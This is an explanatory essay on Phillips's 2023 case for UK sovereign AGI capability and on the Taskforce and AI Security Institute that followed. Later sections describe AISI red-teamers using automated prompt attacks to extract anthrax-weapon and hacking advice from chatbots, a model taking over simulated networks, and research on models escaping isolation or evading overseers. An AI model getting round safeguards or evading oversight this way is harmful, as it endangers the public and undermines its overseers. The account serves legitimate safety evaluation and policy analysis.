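# James W. Phillips's 2023 proposal for UK state capability in AGI safety, and what the government built

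## The 2023 essay: its argument and its three proposals

In March 2023 James W. Phillips, a neuroscientist who had advised the British prime minister Boris Johnson on science and technology, published the online essay "Securing Liberal Democratic Control of AGI through UK Leadership". Phillips defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI "capable of performing most cognitive labour a human can do". Nobody had built such a system, but a few American-owned companies were trying to, and Phillips worried that Western governments were letting those companies gain control of it. He recommended that the UK buy supercomputers on the scale of the companies' machines, take its advice from people at the forefront of the field, and build up an elite public research laboratory.

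### AI and the author in March 2023

These companies build foundation models, which are large AI models that learn from broad data and that users can adapt to many tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Training and running them takes computing power, or compute, most of which comes from graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips, originally developed for video games, suit AI because they do many calculations in parallel. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), a report issued that June by the former party leaders Tony Blair and William Hague, ranked growing compute above better algorithms as the driver of progress. By the report's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 200 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

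Jack Clark reported on Phillips's essay in issue 321 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, the same week that OpenAI announced GPT-4. Clark had worked at OpenAI before co-founding a rival, Anthropic. He wrote that GPT-4 was bigger than its predecessors and trained on more data, and that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything it could do.

Phillips described his odd route into government in Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*. In January 2020 Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, advertised for "weirdos and misfits" to work in Downing Street. Phillips started on 15 April, during the first lockdown and a few months after finishing his doctorate. He worked on rapid COVID testing and on creating the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research with unusual freedom from civil service rules. AI researchers also talked to his team. Phillips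 (2023) recalled in *Mind games*, an October magazine article, that some of these researchers were frightened by the technology they were releasing.

Clark credits the essay to Phillips alone. But Phillips titled a follow-up post "Responses to comments on our democratic control of AGI paper", and the "our" suggests that others may have contributed to the essay.

### The argument and its weak points

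Phillips began by forecasting that AGI might arrive within the decade and have an unprecedented effect on society. He thought "agentic" AGI, meaning systems that pursue goals by acting on their own, might threaten human existence, and he called the current path towards AGI "inherently unsafe". Because American-owned private companies were setting that path, he argued, a democracy that wants a say over AGI needs means of its own, and the UK could take the lead in acquiring them.

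The argument depends far less on the forecast than on the assumption linking its premises to its conclusion, which is that a government cannot steer a technology it lacks the skill to build or examine. If AGI came in 2045, a handful of companies could still control it, though the state would have longer to prepare. Macon-Cooney and colleagues made the assumption explicit, writing that officials cannot regulate what they can neither understand nor predict, and that the British state lacked the expertise to question what went on inside the leading laboratories. They also argued that competition leads companies to give safety a lower priority, and that a company in control of advanced AI could become more powerful than the state.

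They called the remedy "sovereign, democratically controlled capability". A sovereign capability is something a state can do with people, machines and legal powers under its own control, without a foreign company's consent. Not everyone who fears AGI thinks a country like the UK needs one. A guest commentator for RUSI, the London defence think tank, argued that true AI sovereignty lies in prohibiting superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests bargaining for access to American models, either by backing US foreign policy or by threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Both routes would still require some technical staff, either to inspect compliance with a ban or to judge what the access is worth. These alternatives therefore weaken the case for a supercomputer to match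 OpenAI's more than they weaken the case for experts in government.

Britain's dependence on foreigners is the premise with the clearest support by late 2026. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes how British firms that had begun building on a frontier Anthropic model lost access to it overnight in June 2026 because of a decision in another country. Anthropic objected that it had received little detail and saw no evidence of a serious flaw. The episode confirms that a foreign decision can cut off Britain's access, but it fits less well with Phillips's picture of companies in charge, because the decision was apparently imposed on Anthropic too.

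The forecast has three years left to run and looks less bold than it did in 2023. The claim "inherently unsafe" is harder to judge. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* cites a December 2025 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, which warned that the worst case was a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". That warning supports calling present methods unsafe as things stand, but "inherently" would require showing that no repair could make them safe, which nobody has done.

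Clark reached much the same conclusion as Phillips but relied less on safety. He saw GPT-4 as more important politically than technically, describing it as a tireless knowledge worker owned by a single private company. He compared it to an oil refinery at the dawn of the oil age. The ability to train such models was political "hard power", he argued, and when hard power has developed outside the state, the result has been either a messy revolution or a wild overreaction by the state to get it back. He found the three recommendations sensible and thought almost any country could adopt them. His argument would hold even if every model were perfectly safe, so it usefully supplements Phillips's. Clark was also a founder of one of the companies whose power he was describing, so he had little to gain by making the argument.

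### The three proposals

Phillips asked the UK to do the following:

1. Procure national AI supercomputers "comparable to leading US private labs".
2. Create an advisory group with expertise in frontier technology, as opposed to "legacy academic" expertise, to identify the major AI research projects that should run on those machines.
3. Grow an elite public-sector laboratory, under a leader with both technical skill and entrepreneurial experience, to build a research agenda at the frontier of AI.

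A month earlier, the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose*, the first report in the Blair–Hague series, had already proposed parts of this. It called for the government to lead the development of sovereign general-purpose AI and the supercomputers needed for it. The report's main aim was better public services, whereas Phillips wanted similar capabilities to keep some democratic control over AGI.

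The three proposals depend on one another. On their own, the supercomputers would probably have been shared among researchers in every scientific field, as the state's existing chips were. The advisory group was meant to concentrate them on a few large projects. The group needed a machine to allocate and a laboratory able to carry out the projects it chose. A laboratory without compute on the companies' scale could not do frontier research or easily hire people used to doing it.

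Macon-Cooney and colleagues observed that expertise in cutting-edge AI sat largely inside the frontier companies. An advisory group of frontier technologists would therefore draw, at least at first, on the firms that the state hoped to counterbalance. Only the laboratory could end that reliance. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted public research at the frontier partly to give government a source of advice without this conflict of interest.

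They argued against relying on established academics. They wrote that government advisers had not noticed the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, or its use in those models until ChatGPT made headlines. The latest AI strategies from the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for AI), the University of Cambridge and the government itself barely mentioned AGI or language models. Neural networks had been out of fashion in Britain until about 2013, so many senior professors had made their names in approaches that the field had since left behind. In *Snippets 10*, a blog post from the same month as the essay, Cummings similarly complained that Whitehall had little top technical talent. But he, Phillips and the Blair–Hague authors moved in overlapping circles, so their agreement should not count as several independent findings.

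### The compute gap

Phillips wrote that OpenAI was training GPT-4 and its successors for months on tens of thousands of top-specification GPUs, while the whole UK public sector had fewer than 1,000. This comparison gave the essay its best-known figure, that one laboratory in California was using "at least 25x" the state's total to train a single model. Twenty-five times 1,000 is 25,000 GPUs, the low end of "tens of thousands".

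He also likened the OpenAI system to an exaflop supercomputer, which performs a billion billion calculations a second. The comparison is about right. Nvidia's A100, the standard training chip of the period, peaks at 19.5 trillion calculations a second in the high-precision arithmetic used to rank supercomputers, so 25,000 of them would reach about half an exaflop. In the lower-precision arithmetic that is enough for training AI, the same chips reach nearly eight exaflops.

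The ratio is uncertain and could be too high or too low. OpenAI had published nothing about the compute behind GPT-4, as Clark pointed out in the same newsletter, so the American figure was an outside estimate. In Britain, no AI project could have had all 1,000 chips to itself. If AI researchers had got a tenth of them, the practical gap would have been 250-fold.

According to Cummings, the government had just announced that it might acquire 3,000 more GPUs. He put this at about a thirtieth of a serious goal, which he thought was roughly 100,000. The purchase would have more than quadrupled the state's stock, but it was only about an eighth of what Phillips thought OpenAI was already using.

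The compute needed to be "comparable to leading US private labs" was also rising. Macon-Cooney and colleagues estimated that the compute behind the largest training runs doubled about every six months, though they doubted that this pace would fully hold. At that rate, a machine that matched the leading labs on the day it opened would have a sixteenth of the compute they were using two years later. Even with much slower growth, Phillips's first request would be a very expensive ongoing commitment rather than a single purchase.

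### The COVID testing dispute

Phillips's time in Downing Street helps explain why he cared so much about who would be in charge. In the spring of 2020, British regulations allowed only Covid tests at least as accurate as PCR, a laboratory method that officials said caught 99% of infections. Before he started the job, Phillips spent ten days phoning scientists to find out what the government was missing. Some told him that speed and scale mattered as much as accuracy.

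Suppose a town of 100,000 people has 1,000 infected residents. A laboratory that tests 5,000 people chosen at random will find about 50 of them. A cheap test that everyone takes, but that misses half of all infections, will find 500.

By Phillips's account in Statecraft, the officials who could have changed the policy lacked the scientific training to judge this argument, and they followed the advice of international bodies over that of a group of outsiders. About three months of notes and meetings did not change the policy. Cummings then asked Phillips to write the case down, and Phillips spent a Sunday afternoon on a 20-page document that included a list of what a critic would have to refute. In July Cummings raised the matter on a call that included Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Jonathan Van-Tam, the deputy chief medical officer, and nearly everyone agreed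 with the argument.

The organisation that ran PCR testing then took on rapid testing as well, so people who had blocked the idea were now managing it. Months of argument followed about why the policy had changed. Phillips concluded that for anything outside the consensus "you really need to hire a bespoke team". He also argued that managers who do not understand a problem cannot tell which specialists they lack, so the levels below them end up without the right expertise too.

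Much of the essay's third proposal resembles this. It calls for a new laboratory instead of a new task for an old institution, and for a technical leader who knows whom to hire. ARIA's founders followed the same logic. They chose its leadership first and left its business case, which normally sets out years of a public body's plans, essentially empty.

However, Phillips told the story after he wrote the essay, and in his telling he was the one who had been right. The story also gives less support to the jibe about "legacy academic" expertise than one might expect. Vallance and Van-Tam were highly established scientists, and they accepted the argument in a single meeting once somebody put it to them. Phillips himself credits John Bell, Oxford's Regius Professor of Medicine, with getting the programme moving. The obstacle in 2020 was officials who could not weigh technical evidence. The missed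 transformer is better evidence than the COVID tests on whether senior AI professors were a similar obstacle in 2023.

### Would a public laboratory speed up the race?

If the danger comes from companies racing one another, a state that buys the same machines and hires the same people may become another competitor. Other governments may then feel they have to follow. This worry has some basis. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* reports that in November 2024 the top recommendation of a commission advising the US Congress was a state programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence capability".

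Phillips's later work partly answers this. The June 2023 report proposed a national AI safety laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel. According to an extract that the Tony Blair Institute posted online, it should assess the frontier "rather than push the frontier further in terms of capability absent safety improvements". The laboratory would also look for new kinds of algorithm whose workings people can interpret, research that commercial laboratories had little reason to fund. This plan fits the premise that the commercial laboratories' path is inherently unsafe much better than imitating them does, because on that premise a public laboratory that took the same path would be dangerous too.

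The qualification at the end of that quotation is loose. It would let a laboratory advance capabilities provided it also improved safety, and somebody would have to decide how much safety was enough. The extract also calls for enough resources to work at the cutting edge, using DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as the benchmark. Staff who study frontier AI at that level learn how to advance it. Still, a British laboratory with 25,000 chips would only have been catching up with OpenAI's last model, so the more likely harm was the example it would set for richer states.

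In July 2023, Phillips debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it by present methods. In *Should we fear AI?*, Phillips and Yudkowsky (2023) agreed that nobody knows how to align such a machine with human values. Yudkowsky trusted neither governments nor private laboratories to manage it, and wanted everyone to stop. Phillips replied that a halt was politically impossible because neither China nor the West could verify that the other had no secret laboratory. He preferred a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, with transparency on both sides and public investment in interpretable algorithms. Low trust would hamper that scheme too, but it requires less at the outset, because a joint laboratory can do useful work while some countries stay outside it, whereas one secret project defeats a ban.

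By October Phillips was again raising the idea of an international laboratory, alongside caps on the compute used in training. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) makes similar proposals for a multinational AGI consortium under democratic oversight and a global limit on compute. Neither idea is among Phillips's three proposals of March, which were for the UK to carry out alone.

### State control and democratic control

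Phillips promises "liberal democratic control" in his title, but his three proposals would give capability to a democratic state, which several writers have since argued is not the same thing. *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), distinguishes democratising AI from putting a democratic government in charge of it. On this view, civil liberties survive today partly because power is spread fairly evenly, and a government that alone held ASI would leave people only the freedoms it chose to allow. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a hypothetical case in which an American defence agency builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to keep it. The system defeats the troops sent by the president, and the agency ignores a law passed by Congress.

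That scenario assumes a system powerful enough to beat an army. While systems are well short of that, elections, courts and budgets still bind a public laboratory in ways that they do not bind a company. But the problem starts before AI is that powerful. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that government centralisation can itself concentrate control of AI, and that officials, like chief executives, could demand exclusive access to the best systems on security grounds. Public consultation would not be enough to prevent this, because whoever sets the agenda decides where the public's views count. Tech Policy Press' *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* makes this point about companies that consult the public, but it applies to ministries too.

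The three proposals do not themselves create a role for Parliament or the public, and the lessons Phillips drew from COVID favour a strong leader and freedom from routine oversight. When Statecraft asked him about the tension between ARIA's exemptions and democratic accountability, he answered that rules meant to protect public money often waste it, and that officials follow them to have something to show a parliamentary committee. ARIA does answer to a board that ministers appoint, and a minister can close it with a signature after ten years.

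Those safeguards are reasonable for ARIA, a research funder with a budget of about £400 million a year, because the worst it is likely to do is spend the money badly. A laboratory that succeeded in building what Phillips described would need much closer supervision than ARIA gets, by people with the technical skill to understand its work. Phillips proposed to address the shortage of such people in government by hiring them into the laboratory and its advisory group, which would leave Parliament as short of them as before.

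## The 2023 Taskforce and the choice between building AI and testing it

The British government first announced a taskforce on foundation models in March 2023, the same week that Clark's newsletter covered Phillips's essay. The Integrated Review Refresh, a policy paper on defence and foreign affairs, included the announcement but was vague about what the taskforce would do. Tech Monitor reported that Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, would lead it, and that analysts hoped it would call for a British language model. By September the taskforce had a different chair, who was hiring people to test AI companies' models rather than build a rival to them.

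### From sovereign models to safety research

On 24 April the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an initial £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, on top of about £900 million for computing in the March Budget. The UK government's press release that day, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, promised "sovereign" national capabilities. The £100 million would pay for foundation model infrastructure and AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The Taskforce would also help steer the Budget's computing money towards foundation models. Ministers mentioned safety often, but mainly as something businesses and the public would want before they adopted the technology. The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) reported that the Taskforce would develop foundation models itself, a natural reading of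 the announcement.

Ian Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce on 18 June. He had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and he co-wrote an annual report on the state of AI. Ministers offered him the same "agility and delegated authority" as the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, which dropped the word "sovereign". Hogarth's main task for the next few months was safety research ahead of an international summit, and AI companies had promised him early or priority access to their models.

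On 7 September ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), they said the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk from the most advanced systems. They still listed strengthening British AI and using AI in the public sector among its goals, so the April programme formally remained in place.

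None of these documents explains why the emphasis changed between April and June, but Sunak was hearing about the dangers from people other than Phillips. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, briefed him in 2023 on whether AI threatened human existence, according to the New Statesman (2026). Sunak's choice of Hogarth as chair also made a focus on safety likely. In a *Financial Times* essay, which Today in the Markets reposted, Hogarth described his anger that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth "without democratic oversight".

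### Did the essay have any influence?

Others had argued to ministers for a national capability before Phillips published his essay. In December 2022, the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the government, drafted a memo titled *The UK Large Language Models opportunity*. The council urged ministers to build "national and sovereign capability" in language models and warned that Britain would otherwise be handing a strategic technology to overseas companies. It wanted the public sector to become an early customer and to use its purchases to help British firms grow. In February 2023, Adrian Joseph of BT, a council member, asked MPs for national investment in language models.

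The April programme looks much more like this memo than like Phillips's essay. Council members made the connection themselves that month in the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), where they welcomed the taskforce and offered to help define its scope. Their reasons differed from his. They wrote about tutoring, healthcare, disinformation and cyberattacks, and did not mention AGI escaping human control. The Budget's computing money also had a separate origin in an official review of Britain's computing needs that finished in March.

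No document links the essay to any of these decisions. Officials had probably settled on the first announcement before the essay appeared, since it followed soon afterwards and a cross-government policy paper takes weeks to clear. In October Phillips attributed the Taskforce to concern over the speed of AI progress and claimed no credit for himself. Hogarth did not need persuading. According to the AI Now Institute, he had argued years earlier, in an essay called "AI nationalism", that AI was a strategic national resource and that countries would compete for talent, compute and data.

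Phillips's essay may still have influenced the government privately, since he had worked in Downing Street and officials seldom record what they read. But it was one of several similar arguments that reached the government at about the same time, and only the AI Council's left a paper trail.

The Blair–Hague report of 13 June, which Phillips co-wrote, had more prominent backers but also came late. It recommended that the Taskforce's leader report directly to the prime minister. Ministers had already promised a direct line to the prime minister and the technology secretary in April, when they said the Taskforce would follow the Vaccine Taskforce model. Hogarth was appointed only five days after the report.

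### Sentinel and its red lines

The report's most original proposal was Sentinel, the national laboratory. Macon-Cooney and colleagues gave it three objectives:

1. Develop ways to examine, control and contain advanced AI, and write regulation alongside that research. Staff would keep some of their tests secret, so that developers could not train future models to pass them.
2. Keep Britain and its partners close to the cutting edge, and give them advice they could trust. Sentinel might, for example, judge whether superintelligence was less than two years away and help to coordinate a slowdown.
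3. Support approaches other than large language models, especially algorithms that people can interpret and control.

The rule against pushing the frontier without safety improvements is part of the second objective. This is the largest change from the essay, in which Phillips set no such limit on his laboratory. Sentinel was also more international. The hope was that within five years it would become the "brain" of a world regulator resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency. Companies might at first share the code and other details of their models voluntarily, and the law could later require them to if enough countries agreed. The proposal called for winding down the Alan Turing Institute's AI work to help pay for Sentinel.

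They kept the essay's ambitions for resources and leadership, though, and turned them into four "red lines". They expected Sentinel to fail if the government crossed even one. The Taskforce was a separate body, but it was the closest thing to Sentinel in 2023.

| Red line | What Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted | What the Taskforce had by autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Enough to work at the cutting edge, with DeepMind's roughly £1 billion a year as the yardstick | An initial £100 million |
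| Freedom | Powers like ARIA's, through legislation if necessary | Delegated authority inside a department whose top official answered for the money |
| Leadership | A technical expert, such as the head of a frontier company's laboratory | An entrepreneur and investor, unpaid and part-time, with an Oxford AI researcher as research director |
| Security | Strong protection against leaks of dangerous models, and containment of dangerous systems | Senior national security officials on the advisory board |

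The proposal said it would be better not to fund such a laboratory at all than to leave it too small to matter globally. The Taskforce falls well short of that standard. But the standard was meant for an organisation doing research at the frontier, and much of the dispute in the summer of 2023 was over whether the Taskforce needed to do that kind of research.

### Two views of the job

It is hard to see how the Taskforce could have built a frontier model with £100 million. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Clifford told MPs that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected the next generation to receive 10 to 100 times that investment. On those figures, the Taskforce could have paid for one model like GPT-4 and some staff, but the new models of 2024 would have overtaken it.

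A state could still build a capable model. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Ben Brooks of the London company Stability AI told peers about an open model, funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, that rivalled GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. A similar model might have served British start-ups and hospitals well, but it would have done little for Phillips's aim of matching the companies at the frontier.

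In July, Clark's *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* argued for testing. His first priority was the ability to put any question to any frontier model, because he thought the Taskforce would achieve nothing useful without it. Its staff could then check the companies' claims and look for ways that people could misuse a model or that a model could act against its makers' intentions. He ranked studies of AI's effects on society lower, because universities and think tanks could do them equally well, and ranked giving out grants last.

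Clark's staffing list totals 15 to 20 people. He did not think they needed to be able to train a frontier model, which would cost far more and involve poorly documented work. He also advised renting machines from a commercial cloud provider, because he expected government supercomputers to be slow to work with. In March he had found Phillips's request for national supercomputers sensible. The two positions are compatible, since testing a model takes far less compute than training one, but under his plan the Taskforce had no reason to wait for the machines in Phillips's first proposal.

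On 21 July 2023, the London AI start-up Conjecture argued in *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* that testing would not be enough. The paper points out that testers learn only about the abilities they happen to find. A model that fails to design a weapon under one set of prompts might succeed under another. And if a bad result only stops a company from releasing a model, its staff can still use the model and a thief can still steal it.

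Conjecture therefore wanted the Taskforce to test models during training and be able to halt the run. Companies operating in Britain would register large training runs in advance. Runs above one compute threshold would face close oversight, and the law would forbid those above a higher threshold by default.

Conjecture was right about the limits of testing, and Clark largely agreed, comparing the work to walking through a car park full of rakes. They disagreed mainly about what to do first. The Taskforce could begin Clark's programme with a small team and the companies' cooperation. Conjecture's programme needed new laws, and the leading American companies could train their models outside British jurisdiction. A threat to shut them out of the British market would have been weak, because they had customers elsewhere.

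Clark had an interest in this choice, because a Taskforce that tested models without training any would neither compete with his company, Anthropic, nor interrupt its work. He wrote in a personal capacity, and he warned just as strongly that companies like his own might capture their regulators. He hoped for a "public option" for superintelligence, meaning more say for the public, academics and governments over how companies deploy AI, not AI run by the state.

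### What Hogarth chose, and the science-fiction objection

On 12 September, Hogarth told the House of Lords' Communications and Digital Committee that his core objective was "state capacity". When he arrived, the technology department had one person with a background in machine learning, who had left his PhD to advise the technology secretary. Eleven weeks later, Hogarth had recruited ten people with experience of frontier AI, some of whom could have earned ten times as much in the private sector. By then he had spent the money mainly on hiring.

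Hogarth thought that OpenAI had made an earnest effort to assess GPT-4, but that governments could no longer leave companies "marking their own homework". Phillips started from a similar worry in his essay, but Hogarth drew a more modest conclusion. He thought the state needed people who understood frontier models well enough to test them, and that it could hire them before it had a frontier laboratory.

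The Taskforce began with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Hogarth said people were briefing the government about potentially serious increases in those risks. He recalled the WannaCry attack, which disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and did £90 million of damage. Clifford also gave MPs a practical reason in November. Companies do not know about the most extreme threats known to security agencies, so they cannot test for them properly. This is the best argument for having a government do any of the testing.

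Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, noted that the Taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and she doubted that AI researchers alone could build good safeguards. Hogarth replied that it was a question of what to do first, and that a start-up trying to do everything at once tends to do nothing. His answer was reasonable eleven weeks in, but it meant that the public-service pilots ministers had promised in April had to wait for the security work.

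Clark expected the objection that ministers were chasing science fiction. He had suggested testing whether a model would hide what it knew about escaping from the isolated computer it ran on, and he admitted that this sounded absurd. He argued that enough people were working on such problems to presume the work legitimate, which is a weak reply, since many people can be wrong together. His better reply was that testing would produce evidence about whether the danger was real, and that this evidence would be as useful to sceptics as to anyone else.

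Clifford rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that more powerful models would arrive in 2024, so all of these risks were close. He also counted bias and election interference as safety issues. The Taskforce's priorities were a more direct answer to the charge than either man gave, because they concerned whether AI would worsen the existing threats from hackers and biological weapons.

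### The advisory board and the end of the AI Council

Phillips's second proposal was for a group of frontier technologists who would choose the major projects for national supercomputers. The Taskforce's external advisory board, which ministers announced in September, had seven members:

- Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of modern neural networks
- Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who had formerly worked at OpenAI
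- Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ
- Matt Collins, deputy national security adviser
- Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a GP and former chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges
- Matt Clifford, as vice-chair

Only Bengio and Christiano were AI researchers on the board. Both had the frontier expertise Phillips wanted, and neither worked for a leading AI company, which eased the worry about conflicts of interest. But the board's job was to guide the Taskforce, and ministers described no role for it in allocating supercomputers. Ministers had come closer to Phillips's idea in April, when they gave the Taskforce itself a role in directing the computing money.

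The appointments also fit poorly with Phillips's complaint about "legacy academic" expertise. Bengio was a professor, the Taskforce's research director, Yarin Gal, came from Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research. Bengio is unlikely to be the sort of academic Phillips meant, since he had kept working on neural networks while most of the field ignored them. It would have been better to distinguish people who understood modern AI from people who did not, since universities employed both.

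Macon-Cooney and colleagues had wanted the AI Council dissolved. It was gone by September, when Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had sat on it, spoke to peers about his time there "when it existed". The report may have contributed to this, although a government with a new £100 million taskforce had its own reasons to drop an older committee.

The council's record was better than critics suggested when they accused the government's advisers of missing language models. Lawrence recalled first trying to advise on the subject in September, apparently of 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. The memo followed in December. The council's members came from industry as well as universities, and included Joseph and Marc Warner, who ran the AI company Faculty. Lawrence's recollection suggests that ministers may have been slow to act on warnings, though it doesn't prove that his advice was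 good or that anyone in government read it. Changing the advisers would not necessarily fix that slowness. Phillips saw the fault among officials too, remarking in his July conversation with Yudkowsky that senior government science advisers did not seem to understand what OpenAI was ultimately trying to build.

### Phillips's verdict and the Bletchley summit

Phillips said in the *Spectator* on 28 October, a few days before the summit, that the government had done "a decent job" of getting ahead by hosting it. He thought the Taskforce had a harder task than the Vaccine Taskforce because everyone in 2020 had agreed that Covid was a problem and that a vaccine was the goal, while governments had no such agreement about AI.

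Phillips was much less happy with how the companies tested their models. They chose their own testing partners and assessed a model only after building it, which did nothing to slow their race. Like Hogarth, he described the companies as marking their own homework. He wanted an independent body to audit each new generation before release, and physical safeguards such as kill switches around advanced models. He did not repeat his call for British supercomputers or a British frontier laboratory, and his interest had moved to binding rules and an international laboratory.

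The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Clifford described the results to MPs the following week. All 28 countries attending, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They also agreed that Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science. In a smaller session without China, nine leading AI companies agreed to let the governments of the G7 and a few partners, such as Singapore and South Korea, test their next models for the most extreme dangers before release.

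Clifford thought the timing mattered because OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor, and he expected commercial pressure to make such a long delay much harder next time. He also said testers should get each model in the form its users would get. If customers could retrain a model on their own data, for example, governments should be able to try that too.

The agreement met part of Phillips's demand, since outsiders would now examine models before release. It did not cover training, where he and Conjecture thought the danger began. It also depended on the companies' goodwill. If British testers found something alarming, they would have to persuade the company not to release the model.

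## The AI Safety Institute as the public laboratory, 2023 to 2026

At the Bletchley summit, Sunak turned the Taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). It is the closest Britain has come to the elite public laboratory in Phillips's third proposal, although it tests other developers' frontier models rather than training its own. Sunak traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised "even them".

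### The new name and the budget

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to focus on crime and national security and to leave bias and freedom of speech alone, which was narrower than the view of safety Clifford had given MPs in 2023. Later that year Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, became interim director, and MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described the appointment as a further step away from safety.

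Judging by its research programme, AISI seems to have changed less than its new name, the AI Security Institute, implies. In mid-2026 it still listed work on the dangers that worried Phillips. The work covered alignment (whether AI systems behave as their makers intend), control of systems that do not, and whether a model could copy itself or evade its overseers.

AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also employs many others, having grown over two years "from dozens to hundreds of staff", according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. Its parent department, DSIT, has set aside £240 million for the four years from April 2026, or £60 million a year. If AISI gets no other money, its budget will shrink slightly even before inflation. It is still well funded for an institute of its kind. The American equivalent receives about $10 million a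 year, roughly an eighth as much, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### How AISI tests a model

Testing begins when a company agrees to let AISI use a model before its public release, which no law requires the company to do. AISI's teams then look for dangerous abilities, mainly in hacking, chemistry, biology and manipulating people, and its red team attacks the safeguards meant to stop users from accessing those abilities.

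The New York Times watched AISI's red team test a chatbot in May 2026. Four researchers asked for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and the chatbot refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest model. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

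The company sees the results first-hand, tries to fix the problems and reports back. AISI also briefs ministers, British security agencies and allied governments. It publishes some findings and keeps many private. That is sensible for a prompt that gets a model to help with anthrax, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge how often companies act on the findings.

If a company refuses to hand over a model, AISI can only ask again or wait for the release and test the public version. If a company submits a model and then ignores an alarming result, AISI can warn ministers but cannot delay the launch.

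How much the companies reveal about training is less clear. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, but AISI advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if the companies discuss their safety methods but withhold the data and techniques that make their models capable. Either way, AISI sees far less than a laboratory that trained its own models would.

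### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its results six days later.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve hidden text. AISI gave each model five runs at the harder challenges, with up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per run. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

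A real attack requires many such skills in sequence, so AISI also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI gave Mythos Preview network access, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

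Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. It would not claim more than that, because its test ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the model's performance was still improving when the token budget ran out, so an attacker with a larger budget might have done better.

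Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly have scored three out of ten. In May AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. The rise from three to six could be partly luck. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had solved it before.

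This episode reflects well on Clark's 2023 plan for the Taskforce. Within a week, a small state team with no frontier model of its own produced evidence that security experts cited widely and that did not rely on Anthropic's own claims. But AISI had no say when Anthropic then chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview to find and repair their own weaknesses.

### What the other research adds

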